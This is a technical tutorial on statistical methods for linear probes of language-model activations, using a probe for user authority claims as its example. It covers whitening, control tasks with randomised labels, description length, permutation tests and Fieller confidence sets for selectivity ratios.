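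Logistic regression gives the tone no weight in this example only because $x_1$ already identifies the claim without error. Adding standard normal noise to $x_1$ makes the tone useful evidence. The log-odds of a doctor claim are then $2x_1+t\ln 4$, so with enough data the weight vector points approximately along $(1,0.69)$, even further towards tone than the difference of means.

Balancing the prompts solves this problem for both methods. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) state in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that the difference of means estimates a concept's direction when the concept changes activations along a fixed direction and the researcher controls the other factors. To stop an image classifier from relying on the background behind a bird, they needed the direction along which the background changes the activation. The difference of means worked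 better for this than the classifier weights they tested.

If balancing isn't possible, labelling the tone can help. The researcher can fit a regression that predicts each coordinate of the activation from $s$ and $t$ together. In the example, this gives $(1,0)$ for the claim and $(0,1)$ for the tone, though the regression would fail if the two always occurred together. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes a probe that also reconstructs activations from known features, partly because correlated features can mislead ordinary probes. Such a probe can only account for features that the researcher has labelled.

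### Whitening

A filter coincides with its pattern when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Whitening transforms the activations so that both conditions hold:

$$\tilde h=\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean. Taking the difference of means $d$ in these new coordinates gives the same scores, up to a constant, as using the weights $\Sigma^{-1}d$ in the old ones. In the formality example,

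$$\Sigma^{-1}d\propto\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},$$

so whitening turns the 84% classifier into the perfect one. It helps detection when activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept. It doesn't improve the estimate of the pattern, since mapping the whitened difference of means back to the original coordinates returns $d$, including anything that $d$ absorbed from the prompts.

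Estimating $\Sigma$ takes a lot of data because, with 4,096 coordinates, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. An estimate from 1,000 prompts has no variance along at least 3,097 independent directions, so it cannot be inverted. One remedy is to add a constant $\lambda$ to each variance before inverting. In the example, this gives weights proportional to $(1+\lambda,-1)$, whose direction approaches that of the difference of means as $\lambda$ grows.

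Some of this adjustment may be desirable even with unlimited data, because the correction depends on how the coordinates vary together, which can change on new prompts. If $x_2$ keeps the same variance but no longer tracks the formality in $x_1$, subtracting $x_2$ adds noise.

| $\lambda$ | Weights | Accuracy on similar prompts | Accuracy when $x_2$ is unrelated to $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 100% | 76% |
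| 1 | (2, −1) | 98% | 81% |
| 3 | (4, −1) | 91% | 83% |
| very large | (1, 0) | 84% | 84% |

The penalty on large weights that researchers usually add to logistic regression has a similar effect. With equal numbers of positive and negative prompts, a very strong penalty on the squared weights makes the direction approach the difference of means. Two papers that report "a logistic regression probe" may therefore have quite different directions if their penalties differ. Haufe and colleagues found in a simulation that this kind of penalty raised the correlation between the weights and the true pattern from 0.44 to 0.76, still well below the correlation for the converted patterns. They warn that simplifying the weights with a penalty does not make them interpretable.

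### Why many directions classify equally well

A model may encode the same concept in several places. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a label $y=\pm1$ appears twice, so that $h=(y,y)$. The weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both classify perfectly, and so does any other pair with a positive sum, such as $(3,-2)$. A researcher who finds one of these directions can use it to read the label, but it is only one of many that work. The pattern, which is the covariance matrix times the weights, is more stable. Every entry of the covariance matrix is 1, so all three weight vectors give the pattern $(1,1)$.

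The training data also leaves the probe's direction underdetermined when there are fewer prompts than dimensions. The activations of 1,000 prompts span at most 1,000 of 4,096 dimensions, so the weights can change along any of the remaining 3,096 or more without changing any training score. A penalty on large weights picks one solution, but that choice reflects the penalty rather than the model.

Refitting a probe can change its weight vector more than its pattern. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, so any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions. Even so, the median cosine between the two least similar weight vectors was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

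Different methods can produce directions that differ more. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) sorted wrong answers to medical questions into three types of failure. Probe weights and difference-of-means vectors reached almost the same accuracy, 51.2% and 51.5%, where chance is 33.3%, but pointed in different directions. A high score doesn't show that a direction is unique either. The hallucination probes in *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) reached an F1 score of 0.98 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1), but the paper notes that it has not established uniqueness.

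A single direction can also combine simpler ones. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example of a model that represents "red" and "triangle" separately. Suppose a probe points along the sum of these two directions, and each feature adds 1 to its score. Red triangles then score 2, other red shapes and triangles of other colours score 1, and everything else scores 0. With a threshold of 1.5, the probe looks like a detector for red triangles, though the model may have no separate feature for them. Similarly, a direction for "an expert endorses this answer" could be the sum of directions for "expert" and "endorsement".

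A concept may also have its own direction without being readable by a linear probe. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* points out that when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, their directions overlap, and recovering one of them can require a nonlinear method. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't prove that the concept is absent.

### Standardised coordinates

Researchers often standardise activations before fitting a probe, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Mehrafarin and Konstas did this so that the penalty would apply equally to all coordinates and a few highly variable ones would not dominate. Unlike whitening, standardising leaves the correlations between coordinates unchanged.

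The weights then belong to the standardised coordinates. To apply them to the original activations, the researcher divides each weight by $\sigma_i$, which can tilt the direction sharply. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the probe gives both a standardised weight of 1. The original weights are

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{10},\tfrac{1}{0.1}\right)=(0.1,\,10).$$

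This vector lies almost entirely along the coordinate that barely varies. The probe still works as a filter, because each coordinate contributes equally to the variation in its score. But the activations have a variance of only about 0.02 along the vector's unit direction, compared with an average of 50 along a random direction. Multiplying the vector by the covariance matrix gives $(10,0.1)$, which lies almost entirely along the other coordinate. Similarly, a difference of means computed in standardised coordinates has to be multiplied by $\sigma_i$, not divided by it, to return to the original coordinates.

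Jiang checked for this problem in small sequence models. Most probe directions carried tens of times as much of the activations' squared size as random directions at the same layer. The exception was a pretrained Mamba, a sequence model that updates a running state instead of using attention, on the task of tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Its probe direction carried no more than the average random direction, so removing it would reveal little about the model. Jiang disregards the results of removing a single direction if it carries less than three times as much as a random one, which is a sensible precaution, although the cutoff is a rule of thumb.

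### What cosine similarity measures

Papers often use the cosine of two directions, $u\cdot v/(\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, to argue that two probes detect the same thing or different things, but the cosine does not depend on how the activations are distributed. In Jiang's example, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have a cosine of zero, yet both directions give the same score to any given prompt. Directions with a high cosine can also give nearly uncorrelated scores. When the coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, as above, $(0,1)$ and $(0.2,0.98)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but their scores have a correlation of only 0.05, because the second direction's small component along the highly variable coordinate dominates its scores.

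For detection, then, the correlation between two probes' scores on held-out prompts is more informative:

$$\mathrm{corr}=\frac{u^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{(u^\top\Sigma u)(v^\top\Sigma v)}}.$$

The correlation between two probes' scores equals the cosine between their directions when the activations are white, meaning they have equal variance in every direction. Neither number is enough to predict the effect of an intervention. Kumar and Chopra's source and user directions, for example, had a high cosine but different effects on the models' answers.

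The size of cosine to expect by chance also depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine with a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 would then be very unlikely by chance, even though only 1% of either vector's squared length lies along the other. Real activations are concentrated in fewer dimensions, so unrelated directions can have larger cosines than this calculation suggests.

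Liu studied a failure in which a model that usually answers correctly goes wrong in a long chain of reasoning, and compared the failure's direction on medical questions with its direction on science and engineering questions. At layer 18, the cosine between the two directions was 0.44 in all 4,096 dimensions and 0.87 after projection onto the three directions along which the activations vary most. Liu concludes that the two subjects share a small subspace and that noise in the other dimensions lowers the similarity. The 0.87 is weak evidence for this, because two random directions in three dimensions have a cosine at least that large, in absolute value, about 13% of the time. The similarity also varied between layers, with an average of 0.89 over layers 10 to 24 but values of only 0.67 at layer 16 and 0.65 at layer 17. The cosine of 0.97 with ten dimensions is stronger evidence, because a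 match that close is very unlikely by chance.

### Probes as sums of a few activations

A list of 4,096 weights is hard to interpret, but researchers can also describe a direction by the prompts that produce it. The difference of means is already a weighted sum of activations. With 500 prompts in each group, each doctor prompt has a weight of 1/500 and each of the others has −1/500. Leask and Al Moubayed found that far fewer can be enough. Their method decomposes probe directions into weighted sums of as few as ten activations while maintaining performance on the task:

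$$w\approx\sum_{i=1}^{10}c_i\,h_i.$$

Ten prompts are few enough for a researcher to read, and reading them can reveal possible confounds. For example, if the prompts with positive coefficients in an authority probe were all urgent, urgency would be an obvious one to test. However, many directions classify equally well, so a different ten prompts might give an equally accurate probe, and the selected prompts may not be the most typical examples of the concept.

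Leask and Al Moubayed's probes are also invariant to affine transformations, which combine a linear change, such as a rotation or stretch, with a shift. To see why a description in terms of prompts helps, suppose fine-tuning changes every activation from $h$ to $Mh+c$. The old weights may no longer work. But the researcher can run the same ten prompts through the new model and combine their activations with the old coefficients. If the coefficients sum to zero, the shift cancels:

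$$\sum_i c_i(Mh_i+c)=M\sum_i c_i h_i,$$

and the direction changes in the same way as the differences between activations. In some of the cases Leask and Al Moubayed examined, simple transformations of this kind partly explained why a probe fitted on a base model performed poorly on its fine-tuned version.

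## Controls with randomised labels

A probe can separate doctor prompts from the rest by memorising which words go with which label, without representing authority. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise like this. They trained the same kind of probe on random labels, which they called a control task, and subtracted its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels to get what they called selectivity. Some researchers also use "selectivity" for a ratio of shifts in probe score, so the difference in accuracy is better called control-task selectivity.

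### A random tag for every word

Hewitt and Liang's probes predicted the part of speech of each word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated English sentences. The 45 possible tags included singular noun and adjective. The probes' inputs were vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model with recurrent layers instead of transformer layers.

The control task assigns each distinct word one random tag, drawn according to the frequencies of the real tags. Every occurrence of a word has the same tag, even for a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb in the real task. The tag of "dog" doesn't help predict the tag of "cat", so the probe has to learn each word separately. But "dog" appears in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe that has memorised its tag also scores well on new sentences. The highest possible accuracy is the share of test words that also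 occur in training, plus whatever guessing achieves on the others.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. The extra capacity therefore mostly helped the probe memorise words. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of this ability while barely reducing accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, randomly switches off inputs and units during training. It didn't help, and with 40% dropout the selectivity of the one-hidden-layer probe fell slightly,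 to 4.1.

A selectivity of zero has no fixed meaning, because selectivity also depends on how hard the control task is. Hewitt and Liang's other task was to find, for each word, the word it depends on grammatically. Its control assigned each distinct word one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 93.0% on these rules and 92.3% on the real grammar, a selectivity of −0.7. Three arbitrary rules are easier to learn than English syntax, so this result doesn't mean that ELMo lacks grammatical information.

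Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to compare ELMo's layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, and that the probe uses it to guess the part of speech. Results from an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors give this idea some support. A probe on that network reached 96.3% accuracy, almost as high as on layer 2, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Choosing a layer by accuracy alone can therefore favour one where word identity is easy to read.

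### Why prompts need a different control

Hewitt and Liang trained on 39,832 sentences, which contain far more words than the vectors have coordinates. A researcher who studies authority often has the opposite problem. Take 470 prompts and a model whose activations have 5,120 coordinates. Let $X$ be the table of activations, with one row per prompt, and let $y$ be a list of 470 labels, each $+1$ or $-1$. If no row is a weighted sum of the others, the weights

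$$w=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$$

satisfy $Xw=y$, so every prompt gets a score exactly equal to its label. Nothing in this formula depends on what the labels mean. The same activations can fit "claims to be a doctor", "was written on a Tuesday" or 470 coin flips without a single error.

In two dimensions, a straight line can separate the positive from the negative points under all eight labellings of three points, provided the three don't lie on one line. With four points at the corners of a square, no line can separate one diagonal pair from the other. In general, a linear probe with a constant term can fit any labelling of up to $d+1$ points in $d$ dimensions if the points are in general position, which here means that no point is a combination of $d$ or fewer others with weights that sum to one. With $2(d+1)$ such points, or 10,242 prompts for 5,120 coordinates, the probe can still fit exactly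 half of all labellings.

The condition fails if the probe reads a token that comes before two prompts diverge, because their activations are then identical and no probe can give them different labels. A strong penalty on the weights can also prevent a perfect fit. Without such a restriction, 100% training accuracy on a few hundred prompts is no evidence that a model represents authority.

Held-out accuracy doesn't have this weakness, but then a control with a separate coin flip for each prompt becomes pointless. The label of a test prompt is independent of its activation and of everything in the training set, so any prediction is right with probability one half. This is true for every probe, layer and model. Selectivity is then simply

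$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}-0.5,$$

apart from sampling noise. The noise is not small. With 94 held-out prompts, a fifth of the 470, the accuracy on one random labelling has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained a classifier to predict from the vectors of two country names whether the countries share a border. For the control, they shuffled the labels across all the examples, retrained the classifier and averaged the results of ten such runs. Control accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all six language models, which they note is what one expects from random binary labels. Subtracting it from the real accuracies of 0.81 to 0.87 gave selectivities of 0.30 to 0.37. Word2Vec was less accurate than BERT (0.849 against 0.856) but more selective (0.36 against 0.34) because its control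 accuracy was 0.49 and BERT's was 0.51, a difference that is probably noise.

### Random labels for groups of prompts

A control is informative only if its random labels are assigned to something that recurs in the test set, as the words did in Hewitt and Liang's sentences. For prompts, the researcher can draw one random label for each topic, template or occupation and give it to every prompt in that group.

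Suppose a contrast set uses 40 occupations, 20 with authority over the question and 20 without, and the real probe reaches 97% on held-out prompts. The researcher then picks 20 of the 40 occupations at random, labels them positive and the rest negative, and trains a control probe. If the control probe reaches 95%, a probe can memorise each occupation's label, so the real probe could reach 97% without a representation of authority. If the control probe reaches only 60%, memorisation is a poor explanation of the real probe's accuracy. A single random draw may resemble the real division, so averaging over many draws is better.

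With few groups, the researcher can try every possible labelling. In three of the eight openings described earlier, A, C and E, the user claims to be a doctor. There are 56 ways to choose three openings out of eight, and one of them is the real labelling. The researcher can fit a probe to each of the 56 and test it on new questions. If nearly all the probes reach 99%, the probe can tell the eight openings apart and could learn any labelling of them. A much higher score for the real labelling would show that A, C and E have something in common that is easy to read. But all three contain the words "I am a doctor", so that common feature could be the wording.

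These controls only work if each group appears in both the training and test data. If the researcher holds out whole occupations, the probe has had no chance to learn their random control labels, and its expected accuracy on them returns to 0.5. The two tests are complementary because the control shows how far lookup could explain the result on familiar occupations, while lookup can't help on new ones, where the researcher has to judge the real accuracy directly.

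High selectivity also doesn't rule out a confound that always accompanies the concept, such as the added instruction that Huang and colleagues' first probes detected. A control with a random label for each topic would probably not have revealed that mistake. The instruction doesn't predict those labels, so the control probe would have scored lower and the flawed probe would have looked highly selective. Detecting such a confound requires prompts that contain it without the concept.

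### Controls for position

Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted control tasks to a confound in their data. Their probes predict whether a copied activation will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the chain of reasoning do so more often, so a probe could do fairly well by estimating position alone. They built two controls around position and measured selectivity as a difference in AUROC instead of accuracy.

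The "origin" control gives all activations at the same position one fixed random label, drawn to preserve the overall success rate. A probe can learn these labels only by reading the position. The "within-position" control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. For example, if copying from token 10 works for 30 questions out of 100 and copying from token 200 works for 5, the shuffled labels still show 30 and 5 successes, but assign them to random questions. A probe can then learn only that copying from token 10 succeeds more often. The table gives the averages over 25 reasoning tasks.

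| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC, origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Selectivity against origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| AUROC, within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that the probes can decode position to some extent. The within-position control is more relevant to the confound because it keeps the actual relation between position and success. That relation alone gives an AUROC only slightly above chance, so position explains little of the real result on average. Position matters more on some tasks, such as multistep arithmetic in Llama, where the within-position control reached an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.88 for the real labels.

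Shuffling labels within a position breaks every other link between activations and labels along with the one of interest. For instance, copying may work more often for easy questions, and a probe that recognised easy questions would then gain selectivity against both controls. Another control could shuffle the labels within each question, which would keep that question's success rate and randomise everything else.

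Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes in the main results, but a probe can have positive selectivity and still perform close to chance. On a task about judging causes, Qwen's probe had an AUROC of 0.524 and a selectivity of 0.042. The control must therefore have scored about 0.482, so the selectivity is positive partly because the control fell below chance. Both scores are worth reporting along with their difference.

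When Mehrafarin and Konstas tested probes from one task on another, they dropped the origin control because a position's random label in one task is unrelated to its label in another. The within-position control remains usable, since early positions may have higher success rates in both tasks. Its probes had average transfer AUROCs of 0.518 and 0.507, compared with 0.663 and 0.630 for the real probes.

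### Does a control task measure only the probe?

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task, because the model's vectors cannot encode tags the researcher has just invented. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by replacing GPT-2's weights with random ones. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, this replacement shouldn't change it.

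| Method | Random tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Random tags, random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 48.75 | 35.76 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 74.48 | 7.66 |

Accuracy fell for all three methods. The prompting method places 200 trainable vectors before the text and uses GPT-2 to predict the tag, without a separate classifier. By Hewitt and Liang's control-task measure, it was the least selective of the three. Its accuracy was 19.8 points higher on real tags than on random ones, compared with 40.8 points for the linear probe. But the test with random weights makes prompting look like the most selective method. It reached only 13% on the real tags, about the same as always guessing the most common tag, while the linear probe reached 39%.

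The likely reason is that a trained model makes words easy to identify, which is most of what the control task requires. Hewitt and Liang's claim about the probe is therefore too strong, although they already assume, when comparing ELMo's layers, that control accuracy depends on the vectors. For authority, high control accuracy on random occupation labels is best attributed to both the activations, which make occupations easy to recognise, and the probe, which can use this.

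### The objection from information theory

A more fundamental objection is that it makes no sense to ask whether a probe reads a property or merely learns the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label $T$ and a representation $R$,

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R).$$

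Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A balanced yes-or-no label has 1 bit of uncertainty. A probe's average penalty on new data, measured in bits, is in expectation at least as large as the remaining uncertainty. For such a label, if a linear probe has a penalty of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the label. If a larger probe lowers the penalty to 0.1 bits, they carry at least 0.9. On this definition, a researcher should always prefer the best-performing probe, however complex, and has no reason to count memorisation against a probe. Pimentel and colleagues point out that people also learn words by memorising them, and that the ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table.

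They acknowledge an awkward consequence of their argument. A model computes its activations from the prompt, so the activations can't contain more information about a label than the prompt does, and they contain exactly as much if no two prompts produce the same activation. In that case, a perfect probe would find the same information about a doctor claim at every layer with access to the whole prompt, even in a network with random weights, so it would measure a property of the prompts rather than of the model.

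So researchers studying authority need more than a measure of mutual information. It is more useful to know how easily later layers, or a monitor, could read the claim. A linear probe measures this roughly, because it allows only a weighted sum. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes may reveal this kind of structure. They recommend that future research define "ease of extraction" properly, but do not define it themselves.

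They do propose a control of their own, which degrades the representation instead of randomising the labels. A control function $c$ replaces each contextual vector with a fixed vector for the word, and the gain is

$$G=I(T;R)-I(T;c(R)),$$

the information that context adds. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits with fixed word vectors and to 0.23 with BERT's contextual ones, a gain of 0.16 bits. For authority, a similar control could replace the activation with a fixed vector for the user's occupation. A small gain would mean that the occupation alone accounts for most of what the probe can predict.

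The true gain can't be negative, but the estimate was negative in several of the eleven languages, with the lowest value (−0.13 bits) in Turkish. Each estimate used the best of 50 trained probes, so even a thorough search doesn't remove the effects of limited data, and the result still depends on how easy a property is to learn.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) concludes, from theory and experiments, that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent if the control is randomised. It recommends either control over the probe's raw penalty.

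### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can learn the labels from the activations. In their setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice sends him the labels in as few bits as possible. The message is short if the labels follow a simple rule and long if Bob needs thousands of examples to learn the rule, even if the final probe is just as accurate.

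In the "online" version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block uncompressed, at 1 bit per yes-or-no label. For each later block, she and the receiver train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to compress the block. A label to which the probe assigns probability $p$ then takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. The table gives an invented example with 800 prompts.

| Block | Probability of correct label, authority | Cost in bits | Probability of correct label, random per occupation | Cost in bits |
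|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts 1–100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Prompts 101–200 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.60 | 74 |
| Prompts 201–400 | 0.95 | 15 | 0.80 | 64 |
| Prompts 401–800 | 0.98 | 12 | 0.98 | 12 |
| Total | | 142 | | 250 |

Both probes reach the same final accuracy, so selectivity computed from accuracy would be zero. Their description lengths still differ because the authority labels took fewer examples to learn. If every prompt had an independent random label, no method could bring the expected description length below 800 bits.

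Voita and Titov found the same pattern on Hewitt and Liang's data, using a probe with two hidden layers on layer 1 of ELMo. Accuracy was only modestly higher on the real tags (97.5%) than on the random ones (91.9%). The online code took 96 kilobits to encode the real tags and 515 to encode the random ones. A different method, which directly includes the complexity of the probe's weights in the code length, gave similar results of 85 and 470 kilobits. They report that these results changed little across ten probe sizes and depths, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to tune their probes to make them selective.

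Description length is therefore a better measure than selectivity when both probes are close to the maximum accuracy, which is common with contrast sets. But it doesn't help with confounds. If a fixed phrase appears in every authority prompt, detecting that phrase is a very simple rule, so the code would be very short.

### Permutation tests

Selectivity gives the size of a difference but not how easily it could arise by chance, which matters with a few hundred prompts. A permutation test estimates this by shuffling the labels many times, refitting the probe after each shuffle and recording its held-out score. If $n_{\ge}$ of $N$ shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

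$$p=\frac{n_{\ge}+1}{N+1}.$$

If 12 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real score, $p=(12+1)/(999+1)=0.013$. Adding one to both counts prevents a p-value of zero, which a finite number of shuffles could never justify.

Independent random labels are useful here, though they were useless as a control task, because this test uses the spread of their scores as well as the average. With 94 held-out prompts, random guessing gets 57 or more right (61%) about 2.5% of the time. An accuracy of 61% would therefore look significant for a single probe, but not for the best of 40 layers. If the layers were independent, at least one would reach 61% by chance in about 64% of such searches. The true figure is lower because neighbouring layers are similar. The researcher doesn't need to know it, because repeating the entire search after each shuffle of the labels, including the choice of layer and penalty,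 gives the right comparison.

Jiang used the same formula to compare the effect of removing a probe's direction with that of removing random directions. With 500 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002. Jiang ran eight main tests and corrected for multiple testing with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next by seven and so on, so the smallest possible corrected value is about 0.016. With only 100 random directions, that value would have been 0.08, and no result could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

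The researcher also has to shuffle labels among independent units. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that probes transferred better between tasks of the same reasoning type than between tasks of different types, with average AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.65 in Llama. They compared 600 pairs of tasks, but the pairs were not independent because each of the 25 tasks appeared in 48 of them. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore shuffled the reasoning types among the tasks. None of 100,000 shuffles produced a difference as large as the observed one.

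The same problem arises with the eight openings. Shuffling the labels of all 4,000 prompts would give a tiny p-value for almost any probe that can tell one opening from another. But the researcher assigned labels to openings, not to individual prompts, so the real grouping should be compared with the 56 ways of choosing three of the eight openings. Even if the real grouping scored highest, the p-value would be 1/56, or about 0.018. Stronger evidence would require more openings rather than more questions.

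## Selectivity ratios against control prompts

Randomised labels measure what a probe could learn without the concept, but not what else moves the score of a finished probe. To find out, a researcher scores control prompts, which share surface features with the authority prompts but lack the authority, and compares the two shifts. Let $\bar z_A$, $\bar z_C$ and $\bar z_N$ be the mean probe scores on authority, control and neutral prompts. The selectivity ratio is

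$$R=\frac{\Delta_A}{\Delta_C}=\frac{\bar z_A-\bar z_N}{\bar z_C-\bar z_N}.$$

If a claim to be a doctor raises the mean score by 6 and a claim to be a plumber raises it by 2, the ratio is 3. Subtracting the neutral mean removes any constant offset, and rescaling the direction multiplies both shifts by the same factor, so the ratio has no units. Comparing ratios across layers, models and papers can still mislead, because a different control, or noise in the denominator, can change the ratio tenfold.

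### Two meanings of selectivity

Control-task selectivity, which Barez and colleagues also define as a difference of accuracies, compares a probe trained on real labels with one trained on random labels. The selectivity ratio compares one probe's scores on two kinds of prompt. A probe can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, Huang and colleagues' flawed probes would have had a selectivity ratio close to 1 with a control prompt containing only the added instruction, but training on random labels would probably not have revealed the flaw.

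A difference also stays meaningful when the control score is zero or negative. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks control-task selectivity during the training of two small language models. On two tasks about grammatical dependencies, selectivity is negative throughout, because the random label of each word is easy to learn. On tasks about the statistics of word sequences, selectivity is higher than the real probe's score, so the control score must be below zero. The control probe cannot predict labels for words it hasn't seen. Dividing the real score by a negative control score would make little sense.

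The ratio also doesn't account for how much scores vary between prompts. Suppose authority shifts the mean score by 6 and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 2. A threshold halfway between the means then classifies 93% of prompts correctly. With a standard deviation of 20, the same threshold classifies only 56% correctly, but the ratio is unchanged. A high ratio therefore doesn't mean that a probe can classify individual prompts accurately.

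Liu uses the similar term "specificity ratio" for the share of a failure's direction that does not overlap with a general direction for wrong answers. It was 0.119 for failures in long chains of reasoning and 0.999 for refusal. The calculation doesn't use control prompts, so these numbers can't be compared with a selectivity ratio.

### A ratio of 30 without an upper limit

Suppose the mean score is 0 on neutral prompts, 6.0 on authority prompts and 0.2 on control prompts that add a sentence about the weather. The ratio is 6.0/0.2 = 30. Each condition has 50 independent prompts, and the scores have a standard deviation of 2.0. A mean of 50 scores then has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{50}=0.28$, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of

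$$\sqrt{0.28^2+0.28^2}=0.4.$$

The authority shift is 15 standard errors from zero, but the control shift is half a standard error from zero, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 1.0. The ratio is about 6 if the true control shift is 1.0, 600 if it is 0.01, and large and negative if it is slightly below zero.

Fieller's method builds a confidence set by testing each candidate ratio $\rho$ against the data. If the true ratio is $\rho$, then $\Delta_A-\rho\Delta_C$ is zero on average. The researcher divides this difference by its standard error and keeps the candidate if the result is less than 1.96 in absolute value. The candidates kept form the 95% confidence set.

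The standard error has to account for the fact that both shifts subtract the same neutral mean. If that mean happens to be too high, both shifts come out too low. The variance of each shift is 0.16 and their covariance is the variance of the neutral mean, 0.08, which gives

$$\mathrm{SE}(\rho)=\sqrt{0.16-2\rho\,(0.08)+0.16\rho^2}=0.4\sqrt{1-\rho+\rho^2}.$$

| Candidate ratio $\rho$ | $6.0-0.2\rho$ | Standard error | Standard errors from zero | Kept? |
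|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 1.2 | yes |
| −5 | 7.0 | 2.2 | 3.1 | no |
| 3 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 5.1 | no |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 | yes |
| 30 | 0.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 | yes |
| 1,000 | −194 | 400 | −0.5 | yes |

The test does not reject any ratio above about 6.4 or below about −9.6. There is no upper limit because, for very large candidate ratios, the test becomes a test of whether the control shift is zero, and a shift of zero is consistent with the data.

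*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) proves that a drawing gives the same confidence set. The control shift is on the horizontal axis and the authority shift is on the vertical axis, with an ellipse of plausible values around the point (0.2, 6.0). The confidence set consists of the slopes of all lines through the origin that hit the ellipse. Here the ellipse crosses the vertical axis, so the set includes the infinite slope of a vertical line.

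Franz (2007) distinguishes three cases in *Ratios*. If the denominator differs significantly from zero, the confidence set is an ordinary interval. If it doesn't, the set is unbounded and excludes either a limited range of values, as in the example, or nothing. The last case would arise if the authority shift were also small, say 0.4. Franz stresses that unbounded sets are unavoidable, because any procedure that always returns finite limits can miss the true ratio far more often than its stated confidence level allows.

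Several common procedures always return finite limits. The delta method, which Franz calls the Taylor method, replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation. Another procedure divides the authority shift and its standard error by the control shift, as if the control shift were known exactly. The table compares them with Fieller's method and adds a second control that shifts the score by 2.0.

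| Method | Control shift 0.2, ratio 30 | Control shift 2.0, ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fieller | above 6.4 or below −9.6 | 2.2 to 4.7 |
| Delta method | −86 to 146 | 2.0 to 4.0 |
| Control shift treated as exact | 26 to 34 | 2.6 to 3.4 |

For the ratio of 30, the delta method gives an interval that includes zero, although the authority shift is certainly not zero. The interval also excludes 200, a value consistent with the data. Treating the control shift as exact gives an interval that is far too narrow. Franz found a similar discrepancy in published data, where Fieller's method gave one ratio an upper limit of 498 and every alternative gave a limit below 10. The limits differed so much because the denominator was only just significantly different from zero.

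Franz also advises against computing a ratio for each question and averaging the ratios in a paired design, where each question appears in every condition. Some denominators will be close to zero and produce enormous ratios of either sign. In Franz's simulations, the intervals from this method became less accurate over part of the range when the sample grew from 20 to 500. Averaging the shifts first and dividing once is better. The delta method and the ordinary bootstrap, which recomputes the ratio on resampled data, are acceptable if the control shift is more than three times its standard error.

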